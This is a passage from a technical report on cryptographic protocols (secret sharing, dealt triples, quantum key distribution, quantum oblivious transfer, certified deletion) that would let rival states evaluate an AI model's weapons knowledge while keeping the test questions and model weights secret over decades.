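| Puma | Three servers | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 200 s | 1.8 GB sent |
| FuseFSS | Two servers and a dealer | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB dealt beforehand |
| Mosformer | Three servers, one of which may cheat | Small transformer | 18 s | 1.5 GB sent |

All of these would be slower over long distances. Ma and colleagues estimate that a BERT run that takes 3.4 seconds over a local network would take 9.9 seconds over a fast long-distance line. They also treat the weights as public unless they say otherwise, so hiding the weights would add work.

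The fastest result of 2026 is the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), which uses two servers that do not collude. It is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the leading earlier two-server system, and it also runs models that earlier systems could not handle, such as Llama 2-70B. It hides the client's questions, but it is only for models whose owner has published the weights, so it does not help a developer who wants to keep them secret.

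Four-server systems such as Tetrad and Fantastic Four, both from 2021, tolerate one server that actively cheats. Their published tests used image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how fast these systems would run a large language model.

### Where the assumption comes back

The masks that add up to zero are a common weak point. Making them from fresh random numbers doubles the traffic, because each party has to send a neighbor one extra random number for every message. Programmers usually avoid this with seeds. In *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-party framework, each party sends the next one a single seed at the start, and the parties stretch the seeds with a pseudorandom generator. Such generators typically run on AES. Each party lacks one of the three seeds. A party that found the missing seed years later could remove the mask from every message it had received, and each unmasked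 message would give it an equation in the pieces it lacks.

*PraxiMLP* also shares real numbers instead of remainders, and no one can pick a random real number with every real number equally likely. If the masks lie between −1,000 and 1,000 and a party receives 1,003, it knows the secret is at least 3. The framework's "practical security" requires only that the range of remaining possible secrets be too large to search.

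The faster comparisons in Mosformer and FuseFSS use function secret sharing, which gives two servers short keys to the two halves of a function. Cheng and colleagues use a 128-bit security parameter for these keys, and the proof by Ma and colleagues covers only observers with limited computing power. A program that avoids seeds and keys may still get its random numbers from the operating system, and Linux produces those by stretching a 256-bit seed with the ChaCha20 cipher. Lasting security needs random bits that come directly from a physical source of noise.

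These shortcuts are still far safer than a public-key protocol because they rely only on symmetric cryptography. With 256-bit seeds, they would probably protect weapons questions until 2054. For a secret that must last until 2104, the parties should avoid the shortcuts and accept the extra traffic.

### Multiplying with dealt numbers

A third party can also stay out of the computation and only supply numbers for it. Cryptographers call these numbers correlated randomness, and Donald Beaver described the basic method in 1991. The dealer picks two random numbers, a = 9 and b = 5, and multiplies them to get c = 45, which leaves 1 after division by 11. It gives a to the tester and b to the developer. It also splits c into two random pieces, 4 for the tester and 8 for the developer. The two parties then multiply x = 4 by w = 7:

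1. The tester sends x − a = −5, which leaves 6.
2. The developer sends w − b = 2.
3. The tester computes 4 × 2 + 4 = 12, which leaves 1.
4. The developer computes 6 × 5 + 8 = 38, which leaves 5.

The two results are shares of the product, since 1 + 5 = 6. The method works because xw = x(w − b) + (x − a)b + ab. The tester can compute the first term, the developer can compute the second, and they already hold shares of the third.

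Deeper in the model, nobody holds x itself, only shares of it. The dealer then splits a and b as well, and the parties open x − a = 6 and w − b = 2 together. They compute shares of

c + 6b + 2a + 6 × 2 = 1 + 30 + 18 + 12 = 61

which again leaves 6.

The 6 the developer recorded fits all eleven possible questions equally well, because a was random. The 2 the tester recorded fits all eleven possible weights.

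### One mask for the weights, new masks for every question

The weights don't change between questions, so the developer can keep the same mask b and send w − b only once. Reusing the mask reveals nothing new because w − b stays the same. For a model with 70 billion weights in 64-bit arithmetic, the mask takes 560 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

Each question needs a new mask. If the tester reused a = 9 for a second question, 6, it would send 6 − 9, which leaves 8. The developer would subtract the 6 sent for the first question from 8 and learn that the two questions differ by 2. Ma and colleagues rule out reuse for this reason. The duplicate one-time pad pages that let codebreakers decrypt Venona telegrams were the same mistake.

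Some systems that run a model partly inside an enclave and partly on an ordinary chip save time by preparing their masking noise in advance. Saini (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, recovered one layer's secrets from a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes, and the attack also works on models with 405 billion. Other designs shuffle the hidden numbers instead of masking them, which takes almost no time. Three of these schemes (STIP, PermLLM and Centaur) have been broken, according to *Cascade*, a post by Ritual, whose researchers devised the attacks.

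The dealer can make a vector of masks for many inputs at once, along with shares of that vector's product with a matrix of masked weights. For Llama2-7B, this takes about 66,000 numbers per layer for each token, or 17 megabytes per token over 32 layers. A separate triple for every multiplication would take more than 100 gigabytes per token.

The activation function is harder. One unconditional method is a one-time table. Suppose the function outputs 1 if a number from 0 to 3 is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, so its table is 0, 0, 1, 1. The dealer shifts the table by a random amount, say 1, to get 1, 0, 0, 1. It splits this into two random-looking tables, 0, 1, 1, 0 for the tester and 1, 1, 1, 1 for the developer. If the hidden number is 3, the parties open 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4. Each party looks up entry 0 in its own table. The tester finds 0 and the developer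 finds 1, and 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, which is correct because 3 is at least 2.

For 16-bit numbers, each table takes 131 kilobytes. A 100-token item needs 35 million activations, so its tables would take 4.6 terabytes. Fast systems use function secret sharing to shrink the tables to short keys, but doing so gives up unconditional security.

Dealt triples for single AND gates are a better compromise. Each triple takes three bits per party. If an activation needs a thousand gates, one item takes 13 gigabytes per party, and the test of 5,153 items takes 68 terabytes. However, the gates need many rounds of messages. If each of the 32 layers took 100 rounds, and each round trip took the 70 milliseconds that Huang and colleagues assume for long distances, a pass through the model would take 224 seconds. This delay matters little in a test with fixed questions, because thousands of items can share the same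 rounds.

### Couriers and destruction

The dealer can send its numbers by courier. Each party needs about 77 terabytes for this test, including the masks for the multiplications. Even if the model's other nonlinear steps quadrupled that, it would fit on about ten 30-terabyte drives. A careless or hostile dealer could make the score wrong by supplying bad triples, so the parties can open a random sample of them, check that c = a × b, and discard the opened ones.

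Anyone who gets the dealer's copy of the masks can read the recording, because 6 + 9 = 4 and 2 + 5 = 7 modulo 11. The tester and the developer have good reason to destroy their own masks after use, since each mask hides only its owner's secret, but neither can be sure that the dealer has destroyed its copy.

The dealer's numbers are harmless until somebody uses them. Two rivals could therefore build a dealing machine together, keep it offline, have it write two sets of drives, and crush it in front of both delegations before the tester sends the first question. They would then have to trust the dealer for days instead of decades.

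One state could still learn the other's secrets by tampering with the machine. If the output of its random-number generator secretly depended on a key, anyone with that key could compute every mask. Each state should therefore bring its own generator, and the machine should add the two outputs, because the sum is random if either generator is sound. A hidden transmitter or memory chip is harder to rule out.

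The fixed weight mask, b, complicates this because the dealer has to know b to deal masks for new questions. Either someone keeps b between tests, or the machine makes all the masks for the series at the start. Since b protects the weights in every run, anyone who ever obtained it would have the whole model.

### Finding a third party for two rivals

A third party that takes part in the computation might be a neutral state, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a company. Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that servers will not collude when one provider controls them all in one place, so renting all three from one cloud company would be a poor choice.

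A third party that appears neutral can also be under another state's control. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and in 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970. A state that remembers this might not accept any third party.

The tester and the developer are unlikely to collude with each other. Each fears that the third party will give its records to the other. Adding an ally on each side does not remove this risk. In a group of five, any three members can recover everything, and each side already has two with its ally, so it needs only the neutral party's records. The parties have to add neutral members instead.

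The table gives the chance that a rival gains control of enough neutral parties during the lifetime of a secret, if each party independently has a 10 or 30 percent chance of coming under the rival's control.

| Parties | Neutral parties | Rival needs | At 10% each | At 30% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 22% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.3% | 13% |

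Adding parties helps a lot if each is fairly trustworthy, but only a little otherwise. Their chances of being compromised are also unlikely to be independent. Neutral states that run the same software share its flaws, and an alliance that wins over one of them may win over its neighbors too.

Larger groups also need more traffic. In older systems that resist cheating, traffic for the nonlinear steps grows with the square of the number of parties. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to linear growth. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) packs several values into each set of shares so that each message carries more, but it was tested only on small image networks.

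### Pooling the records later

An honest majority during the run does not protect the inputs if one party later obtains another's records. Suppose the laboratory in the first example keeps its records, and in 2045 a new government hands them to the developer. The developer then holds two shares of the tester's number, 10 and 2, and can recover it without breaking any encryption. The slope is 2 − 10 = 3 modulo 11, so the question is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. Someone who records a computational protocol can attack it alone, but here they also need another party's records. The laboratory can therefore remove the danger by deleting its records on the evening of the run, though nobody can prove from a distance that it has.

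Stored shares can also be stolen. Smith (2024) warns in *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores* that an attacker with enough time would eventually steal enough of them, one at a time, to recover the secret. The remedy is to refresh the shares regularly. Each party picks a random line through the origin and gives everyone the line's height at their own point. Everyone then adds the heights they receive to their old share.

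In the example, the tester's 4 has the shares 7, 10 and 2. If the new lines add up to 5z, the parties add 5, 10 and 4 to their shares and get 1, 9 and 6. These lie on the line 4 + 8z, so the secret is still 4. A thief who stole the old 7 in 2030 and the new 9 in 2035 would compute 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, which is wrong, and any other secret would fit the two numbers equally well. Smith suggests a refresh once a year or after a security incident. The members of the group can change at the same time, so a laboratory whose government becomes unfriendly could hand its role to another laboratory.

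This is useful for weights that a group stores in shared form between tests. It doesn't protect against parties that keep their old shares, because the old shares 7 and 10 still give 4. It also doesn't change the messages from past runs.

### Several dealers

The parties can also split the dealer's role among several dealers, but two dealers are no better than one. If they were, the tester and the developer could each play one dealer and do without a third party, which is impossible. The same argument applies to two candidate OTs.

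Three dealers are enough if no two of them collude. Each picks random contributions to a and b, and they multiply the totals in secret-shared form, as in the first example. They then send their shares of a, b and c to the tester and the developer. No dealer ever knows a complete mask, and a dealer that colludes with the developer can add only one share to what the developer holds, which is not enough to find a. The dealers must delete their shares or at least never pool them, so the protocol still depends on lasting trust in them, but no single archive contains the secret.

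### Falling back on computation

In 2010, Christoph Lucas, Dominik Raub and Ueli Maurer published a protocol that keeps some protection when the majority turns out to be dishonest. While fewer than half of the parties collude, the security is information-theoretic. If more collude, up to all but one, the remaining party still has computational security. In outline:

1. Each party splits its input x into a random piece r and x ⊕ r.
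2. The parties run a computational protocol that gives one participant lasting protection, as two-party protocols can. This participant is imaginary. All the parties simulate it together with an honest-majority protocol, and it holds the pieces r.
3. If the majority stays honest, nobody ever learns r. Someone who breaks the computational protocol gets only x ⊕ r, which is random.
4. If the majority fails, the colluders learn r but must still break the computational protocol to get x ⊕ r.

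In a protocol with a tester, a developer and one laboratory, a developer that obtained the laboratory's records in 2045 would still have to solve a problem such as plain LWE to learn the tester's secret. If obtaining the records and solving the problem each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of losing the secret would be 1 percent.

In the version with the most privacy, any one party can stop the run. If n parties want to finish despite ρ saboteurs, they have computational protection only against fewer than n − ρ colluders. Two states that can leave a test at any time lose little by accepting the version that anyone can stop. Speed is the bigger obstacle, because the parties have to simulate a participant inside a cryptographic protocol, and nobody appears to have tried this with a language model.

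### Protecting the lines

All of these protocols assume that outsiders cannot read the channels between the parties. If the servers encrypt their traffic in the usual way, a third state that records all of it and later breaks the encryption gets all the shares without any collusion. Smith's design has this gap because the shares, though information-theoretically secure in storage, travel over channels that rely on public-key cryptography.

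One-time pads close this gap. At Puma's rate, the whole test would produce about 114 terabytes of traffic, so the pads would fill four 30-terabyte drives at each end. The parties also need to stop outsiders from altering messages, because flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the contents. A one-time tag does this without relying on a problem being hard to solve. With the secret keys 3 and 5, the tag for the message 4 is 6, the remainder when 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 is divided by 11. A forger who changes the message to 5 needs the tag 9 and can only guess it, with a chance of 1 in 11. With 128-bit numbers, the chance is about 2⁻¹²⁸.

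Quantum key distribution (QKD) generates a one-time pad over the communication line. In the first scheme, published by Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard in 1984, the sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two settings at random. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. Afterwards they announce their settings, keep the bits where these match, and compare a sample. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement uses the wrong setting half the time and so causes errors in a quarter of the kept bits. A sample of 100 bits would fail to reveal this about three times in ten trillion. Nobody can copy the photons to measure them later, so an eavesdropper can't record them for future decryption.

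Security agencies are unenthusiastic about QKD. The NSA objects that it does not authenticate the other party, needs special equipment, depends on relays that hold the key, is hard to validate and is easy to block. The UK's cyber security agency does not endorse it for government or military use. In a joint paper of January 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies called it suitable only for niche uses and prioritized post-quantum cryptography.

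Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf, physicists at ETH Zurich, replied to the NSA in 2023. They consider some of its objections unjustified and expect better technology to resolve the others. Their reply on authentication is convincing, because a short shared key is enough to start, and a forger has to succeed while the exchange is running. The risk of blocking hardly matters to two states that can try again the next day.

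The objection about equipment is stronger. In 2010, researchers showed that they could learn the whole key from two commercial QKD systems by shining bright light into the detectors. A rival state could mount such an attack on a line it can reach. Renner and Wolf look to device-independent QKD, in which users test their equipment through the statistics of its output, but the method has worked only in laboratory experiments.

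Distance is the worst problem for quantum key distribution. Optical fiber loses about half the photons every 15 kilometers, so long routes need relays, and whoever controls a relay can read the key. A satellite can replace the relays, as China's Micius did for a video call between Beijing and Vienna in 2017, but then its owner can read the key. This would be harmless between the tester and the developer if one of them owned the satellite. But if the developer's satellite served the tester's line to the laboratory, the developer could read the laboratory's shares.

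QKD is also slow for this amount of data. At a million bits per second, producing 114 terabytes of pad would take 29 years. At the record of about 116 million bits per second, which a Chinese team reached over 10 kilometers of fiber, it would take three months. A courier could carry the same pad in a briefcase. The main risk is that someone copies the drives on the way, so the parties should send two sets of random numbers by different routes and XOR them, so that a thief would need to copy both.

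## Relying on an assumption only while the protocol runs

With a trusted dealer or an honest majority, the tester and the developer don't have to rely on a mathematical problem being hard, but they may have to trust somebody for decades. They could instead aim for everlasting security, which relies on a problem that only has to stay hard until the protocol ends.

Jörn Müller-Quade and Dominique Unruh wrote a definition that still holds when a protocol becomes part of a larger one, and Unruh, in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* (2013), extended it to quantum messages. Like other security definitions, it compares a real run with a trusted referee. An "environment" stands for everything around the protocol. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and cooperates with the attacker, either in a real run or in an imitation that a simulator produces with only the referee's help. All of them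 have limited computing power. At the end the environment outputs whatever it has kept, which may include quantum states, and the protocol is secure if

TD(real output, imitated output) ≤ μ(k)

TD is the trace distance, the quantum version of the statistical distance Δ. The security parameter k is roughly the key length, and μ(k) is negligible. Even someone with unlimited time and computing power could then not tell which run the environment's records came from.

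An assumption is much safer to use if it only has to hold while the protocol runs. A problem with a 1 in 550 chance of being solved in any given year, the limit suggested earlier for weapons questions, has only about a 1 in 67,000 chance of being solved during a three-day run. The main remaining risk is that someone has already solved the problem and kept the solution secret.

In quantum key distribution, for example, the two parties can authenticate their messages with ordinary digital signatures, and forging the signatures ten years later would not help an attacker.

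### What the parties can share beforehand

Everlasting oblivious transfer (OT) is impossible with ordinary messages alone, as shown earlier, so Unruh examined whether some trusted starting point would help:

| Starting point | Ordinary messages | Quantum messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted coin toss or public random string | No | No |
| Directory of public keys | No | No, if each public key has only one secret key |
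| Shared pairs of entangled particles | – | No |
| Ideal commitments | No | Yes |
| Signature cards | No | Yes |

A signature card is a chip that signs messages for its owner but never gives out its signing key, even to the owner.

With ordinary messages, all of these aids fail because two parties who follow the rules can imitate them by talking to each other. For a coin toss, one party tosses and tells the other the result. If an aid made everlasting OT possible, its imitation would too, and the parties would have everlasting OT from messages alone, which is impossible.

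The argument for quantum messages is similar, but the imitation must not measure anything, because a measurement destroys information that a quantum attacker could have kept. The argument does not apply to commitments and signature cards, because they accept only a definite value. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several values at once, until somebody measures it, and a card has to measure a message to sign it.

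Unruh uses the cards to build commitments:

1. The committer seals its value in a commitment that hides the value statistically.
2. Its card signs the value together with the random number that opens the commitment.
3. When it opens the commitment, the committer proves that it has such a signature without showing it.

The signature binds the committer to one value. The recording never reveals that value before the committer opens it, and the signature scheme only has to resist forgery during the run. Together with quantum OT, these commitments let two parties compute any function with everlasting security on both sides. Classical messages cannot achieve this, even with the cards.

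Two rival states would still have to agree on who makes the cards. But a card is easier to trust than an enclave in one respect, because it never handles the other side's secrets. Someone who extracted its key in 2050 would not learn them.

### Streaming more data than anyone can store

Ueli Maurer proposed another temporary limit in 1992, the bounded-storage model. One party streams so many random bits that nobody can keep them all. Each party stores the bits at some random positions, and they compare positions after the stream ends. If the stream has 10,000 bits and each party keeps 100, they have about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 bit in common. A recorder who stored half of the stream lacks that bit half the time. With 40 bits in common, the recorder has all of them about once in a trillion attempts.

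In 1998, Christian Cachin, Claude Crépeau and Julien Marcil showed how to get OT this way. A simplified version works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver each store bits from the stream, and then the sender announces its positions.
2. The receiver picks two equal groups of those positions. It knows every bit in one group and not in the other, and it puts the groups in an order that depends on its choice.
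3. The sender masks message 0 with the XOR of the first group and message 1 with the XOR of the second.

The sender cannot tell which group the receiver knows. The real protocols add a step that forces one group to be nearly random, so a receiver with a lot of storage cannot pick two groups it knows.

If each party stores s bits of an N-bit stream, they share s²/N bits. Honest parties can therefore stay secure against a recorder whose storage is roughly the square of theirs. Stefan Dziembowski and Maurer proved in 2004 that key agreement in this model can't do substantially better.

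Two states can't rely on a limit on the recorder's storage, because the recorder can buy more tape as the data arrives. Against a recorder with one exabyte (a million terabytes), the quadratic gap would let the parties stream two exabytes while storing about 3 gigabytes each, not counting the list of positions. But at 100 gigabits a second, even one exabyte takes about two and a half years to send. At $5.25 per terabyte, the recorder could store that exabyte on tape for about $5 million, or about $2 million a year. A faster line would shorten the sending time, but the recorder would still pay the same for each exabyte.

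Unruh notes that adding a hardness assumption that must hold only while the protocol runs reduces the traffic. He also notes that the proof treats a hash function as perfectly random, and that there are impossibility results without that idealization. Photons are a better medium because nobody can record a copy of them.

### Oblivious transfer with photons

Charles Bennett, Gilles Brassard, Claude Crépeau and Marie-Hélène Skubiszewska published a quantum OT protocol in 1992, based on an idea of Crépeau and Joe Kilian. It uses the same kind of photons as quantum key distribution, in two settings called straight and diagonal here. Measuring a photon in the wrong setting gives a random result and destroys the bit.

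1. The sender sends photons with random bits in random settings.
2. The receiver measures each one in a setting that it picks at random.
3. The receiver commits to its setting and its result for every photon.
4. The sender picks some photons at random as a test. The receiver opens those commitments, and the sender checks that the results are right wherever the settings match. Both discard the tested photons.
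5. The sender announces its settings for the rest.
6. The receiver sorts these photons into a group where the settings match and a group where they don't. It sends both groups in an order that depends on which message it wants.
7. The sender masks message 0 with its bits from the first group and message 1 with its bits from the second.

Here is a run with eight photons, where S is straight and D is diagonal:

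| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender's setting | S | D | S | S | D | D | S | D |
| Receiver's setting | S | S | S | D | D | S | D | D |
| Receiver's result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sender tests photons 1 and 2. The settings match for photon 1, and the receiver's result is correct. Among the remaining photons, the settings match for 3, 5 and 8. A receiver that wants message 1 sends the groups {4, 6, 7} and {3, 5, 8}. The sender's bits in the second group are 1, 0 and 0, whose XOR is 1, and the receiver can compute the same mask. In the first group, the sender's mask is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. The receiver's results for that group XOR to 1, but they are random because the settings didn't match.

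Real runs use millions of photons, because the parties must also correct transmission errors and hash each group down to a short key.

The commitments stop the receiver from storing the photons until step 5, when it could measure all of them in the announced settings and read both messages. A receiver that stores the photons and commits to guesses gets, on average, half of the matching photons in the test wrong. If the test includes 40 such photons, it passes about once in a trillion attempts.

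### How long the commitments have to hold

*Performance of Practical Quantum Oblivious Key Distribution* (Lemus, Schiansky and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments that Moni Naor designed in 1991. With overwhelming probability, nobody can open one of these commitments in two ways, even with unlimited computing power, but its contents stay hidden only while a hash function remains unbroken. The sender's messages are therefore statistically safe, but a sender that later breaks the hash function can read the receiver's settings and learn the receiver's choice by seeing which group matches the sender's own.

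For everlasting security, the designer would use the opposite type of commitment, which hides its contents forever but prevents changes to them only while the hash function holds. After step 5, it no longer matters whether the receiver can change its commitments, because it has measured the photons and the bits in the unmatched group no longer exist on its side. Lemus and colleagues propose this change of commitment type as future work, so that the OT would survive a later attack on the hash function.

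However, Unruh's impossibility theorem for quantum messages applies to this design. A receiver with a large enough quantum memory could run steps 2 and 3 in superposition, without reading any results. The commitments would not expose this, since they reveal nothing about their contents. The receiver could keep the resulting quantum state until it had enough computing power to undo the commitments, restore the photons of the unmatched group, and measure them in the settings the sender had announced. Unruh's signature cards prevent this by forcing the receiver to make the measurement.

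In practice this gap is small for a test run in the next few years. To exploit it, the receiver would have to preserve the states of millions of photons until it could break the commitments, and today's laboratories control only thousands of atoms. A receiver that used ordinary detectors in 2027 would have no stored states to attack in 2050.

The parties can also drop the commitments and rely on the limits of quantum memory. The sender waits, say for a second, before announcing its settings, and a receiver that cannot store photons that long has to measure them. Neither side's security then depends on a computationally hard problem. Unruh objects that everyone must stop using such protocols once quantum memory becomes cheap. Runs completed before then stay safe, however, so the objection matters less for a handful of tests than for a permanent system.

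### Doing without public-key cryptography

In the early 1990s, researchers believed that quantum mechanics could also supply unbreakable commitments, which would have given OT without any assumption. Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved in 1997 that such commitments are impossible. Researchers then asked how weak an assumption would be enough.

At conferences in 2021, two teams presented proofs that quantum OT needs only a one-way function that resists quantum computers. The proofs appear in *One-Way Functions Imply Secure Computation in a Quantum World* (Bartusek, Coladangelo and colleagues, 2020) and *Oblivious Transfer is in MiniQCrypt*. Even if every structured problem, including those based on lattices and codes, were broken, the tester and the developer could still get OT from photons and a hash function.

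The proofs need a simulator that can read a cheater's commitments and open its own to any value, and ordinary commitments allow neither. Bartusek and colleagues get both properties by using more photons. To prove that it measured the sender's photons, the receiver sends photons of its own, and the sender must prove that it measured them. Their version protects one side statistically, and the parties can reverse the OT to choose which side. *A Practical Protocol for Quantum Oblivious Transfer from One-Way Functions* (2024) makes the protocol more practical by letting the simulator fail slightly more often when it reads a cheater's commitments.

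### What the experiments achieved

Lemus and colleagues ran their protocol with entangled photons and about 100 meters of fiber between the source and the detectors. In *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026), Hanouz, Kaplan and colleagues used equipment built for quantum key distribution.

| | Lemus and colleagues | Hanouz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photons per OT | 5.9 million | 12.6 million |
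| Time per OT | 43 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Error rate the run allowed | 1.14% | 2.5% |
| Highest error rate in theory | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a security failure per OT | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 4 million |

Both experiments fall short of the usual standard for statistical security, a failure chance of at most about 1 in a trillion. The failure chances also add up over repeated OTs, reaching about 1 in 400,000 for 128 OTs in the first experiment and 1 in 33,000 in the second. About 60 percent more photons would bring a single OT to the standard, according to the formula of Lemus and colleagues.

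These rates are high enough for base OTs, since 128 of them would take about an hour and a half with the first set-up and 13 hours with the second. OT extension could turn them into billions of OTs. The protocol would then use no public-key cryptography, but it would rely on a cipher and a hash function, so its protection would no longer be everlasting.

Without OT extension, only very small computations are practical. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 AND gates, which require 64 OTs in the secret-sharing protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Two states could check in 46 minutes whether a secret score exceeds a secret threshold. The 7.7 million OTs for the tester's input in the Llama2-7B test would take more than ten years on one machine, or four days on a thousand. The 1.1 billion OTs for the activation steps of a single test item would take 1,500 years on one machine.

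*Experimental Secure Multiparty Computation from Quantum Oblivious Transfer with Bit Commitment* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates, about 66 kilobits per second at signal losses up to about 10 decibels (roughly 50 kilometers of fiber). The rate fell to 5 kilobits per second at 22 decibels (about 110 kilometers) and to zero at 27 decibels. The experiment also used this OT to let two banks find which accounts on one bank's blacklist were on the other's list of active accounts, and the running time was nearly the same as with ordinary OT.

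But their security level was much lower. They estimated that getting around the commitments and stealing both messages would take about 2.8 × 10¹² steps. A thousand processors, each performing a billion steps a second, could do this in about three seconds. An attacker who had these processors and could store the photons for that long could have cheated during the run.

Distance is less of a problem for OT than for key distribution. Two parties that trust each other may use a long line because they are far apart, but Lemus and colleagues point out that two parties that distrust each other are no less safe in the same building. The tester's and developer's delegations could bring their equipment to one site and connect it with a short fiber, which would keep the error rate down.

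### Tampering with the equipment

Security proofs for quantum protocols describe ideal devices. *Security in quantum cryptography* (Portmann and Renner, 2021) warns that if the description leaves out something the real device emits, the proof does not cover that device. In key distribution, the two ends cooperate against an eavesdropper, but in oblivious transfer the attacker may control the other end of the fiber. It can then send any light it chooses and report anything about the light it receives.

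Real sources sometimes emit two photons with the same bit and setting, which a cheating receiver can exploit. It can measure one photon in each setting, or store one until the sender announces its settings. It can also make these pairs more common in the final groups by falsely reporting single photons as lost. Zhang and colleagues counter this by randomly varying the brightness of the pulses and checking that the reported losses fit each brightness. Lemus and colleagues count how often their own detectors register a double emission, estimate how many they miss, and stop if the figure is above 0.37 percent.

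A cheating sender can send an unusual pulse that may make several of the receiver's detectors click at once. If an honest receiver reports such rounds as failures, it can reveal which setting it used, and therefore its choice. Lemus and colleagues therefore have the receiver accept a double click within one setting, assign it a random bit, and report every other unusual pattern as a failure.

An attacker could also target the random-number generators. If it could predict the sender's settings, it could measure every photon correctly. In Lemus and colleagues' experiment, a beam splitter sends each photon to one setting or the other at random, so there is no separate generator to corrupt.

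Most of these attacks have to succeed during the run, which is what everlasting security is meant to achieve. A leak that gets into the records is worse. In 2007, Antía Lamas-Linares and Christian Kurtsiefer showed that the exact click times announced in a key distribution system could reveal part of the key, because the detectors responded at slightly different speeds. In an OT, a sender that had recorded such times could use them years later to work out the receiver's choices. The parties should round the times as coarsely as the protocol allows before exchanging them.

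### Proving that a record is gone

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a party that holds its record in quantum form can prove that it destroyed the record, which is impossible with ordinary messages. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, show how to add such a proof to many kinds of encryption. To encrypt one bit:

1. The sender prepares photons with random bits in random settings, and sends them.
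2. It takes the XOR of the bits in the straight photons and uses it to mask the message.
3. It sends the masked message and the list of settings, both encrypted in the ordinary way.

A holder with the decryption key learns the settings, measures the straight photons and removes the mask. To delete the message, a holder measures every photon in the diagonal setting and sends the results back to the sender, who checks them against the photons that were prepared in that setting.

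For example, suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the settings are S, D, S, D, D, S. The straight photons carry 1, 1 and 1, whose XOR is 1, so the message 0 becomes 1. A correct deletion certificate lists 0, 1 and 0 for photons 2, 4 and 5. A holder that measured every photon in the straight setting to save the mask would get those three bits right with probability 1/8. With hundreds of photons, it would have practically no chance of producing a correct certificate.

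The holder doesn't know the settings when it writes the certificate, because they are still encrypted. To pass the check, it has to measure nearly all the photons diagonally, which destroys the mask. Bartusek and Khurana prove that if the holder has limited computing power until it sends a valid certificate, what it has left is almost exactly the same whether the message was 0 or 1. If it later breaks the encryption, it learns the settings but almost nothing about the message, because it has already measured the photons.

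Bartusek and Khurana extend this to two-party computation and call the result everlasting security transfer. Suppose the protocol starts out protecting the tester's questions forever and the developer's weights only computationally. After the run, the tester can send a certificate that it has deleted its record. From then on, the weights are safe even from a tester with unlimited computing power, while the questions have only computational protection. The parties still cannot protect both forever, but they can wait for the result before deciding which to protect. In Bartusek and Khurana's example, the millionaires' problem, the lasting protection can go to the poorer millionaire once both know who that is. A tester and a developer could agree that the tester must delete its record if the model turns out to know a lot about weapons.

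The tester might refuse to provide the deletion certificate, and *Certified Everlasting Functional Encryption* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2022) points out that the other side can then only penalize the tester. The certificate is still useful in a treaty, because the other side would notice immediately if it were missing but would never detect a hidden copy of an ordinary transcript.

Hiroka and colleagues also construct garbled circuits with certified deletion, and an encryption scheme in which the holder of a special key learns one function of the hidden data and nothing else. Once the holder has sent a valid deletion certificate, it can learn only the function's value, even with unlimited computing power. This is close to what a model test needs, with the score as the function's value. One version uses an ordinary certificate but relies on an idealized hash function, while the other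 avoids that idealization but uses a quantum state as the certificate.

All this requires quantum memory that works until deletion. If each committed bit took a hundred photons, the commitments for a single OT like that of Lemus and colleagues would mean storing more than a billion photons. Homomorphic encryption with certified deletion is even further off. The developer would have to run the whole model on a quantum computer, return the encrypted result without measuring anything along the way, and then run the computation backwards before deleting the questions. The proof also assumes the developer behaves honestly during the computation.

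### Temporary assumptions with an honest majority

If the parties assume that a majority of them are honest, they can get everlasting security with ordinary messages and an ordinary hash function. In 2022, Benny Applebaum, Eliran Kachlon and Arpita Patra published protocols of this type that finish in three rounds, even if a minority of the parties cheats and tries to stop the others from getting the result. Earlier work had shown that two rounds are not enough.

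The protocols need a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. They use it to build commitments that hide their contents forever. If fewer than a third of the parties cheat, any one-way function is enough.

Honest-majority protocols can keep data secret without any computational assumption, so a temporary one only makes them faster. It does so by reducing the number of rounds, which helps when every message has to cross an ocean. But the version with everlasting security covers only shallow computations, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so the parties would have to split a language model into many shallow steps and run the protocol for each. The version that tolerates the most cheaters also suits only small groups, but a test with three to nine parties is small enough.

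## Limiting what is recorded, with two worked cases

Besides choosing a protocol, the tester and the developer can decide what goes into the run, what comes out and where it takes place. These choices help regardless of the cryptography used, because someone who records the run can't later decrypt a question that the tester didn't send.

### Sending fewer questions

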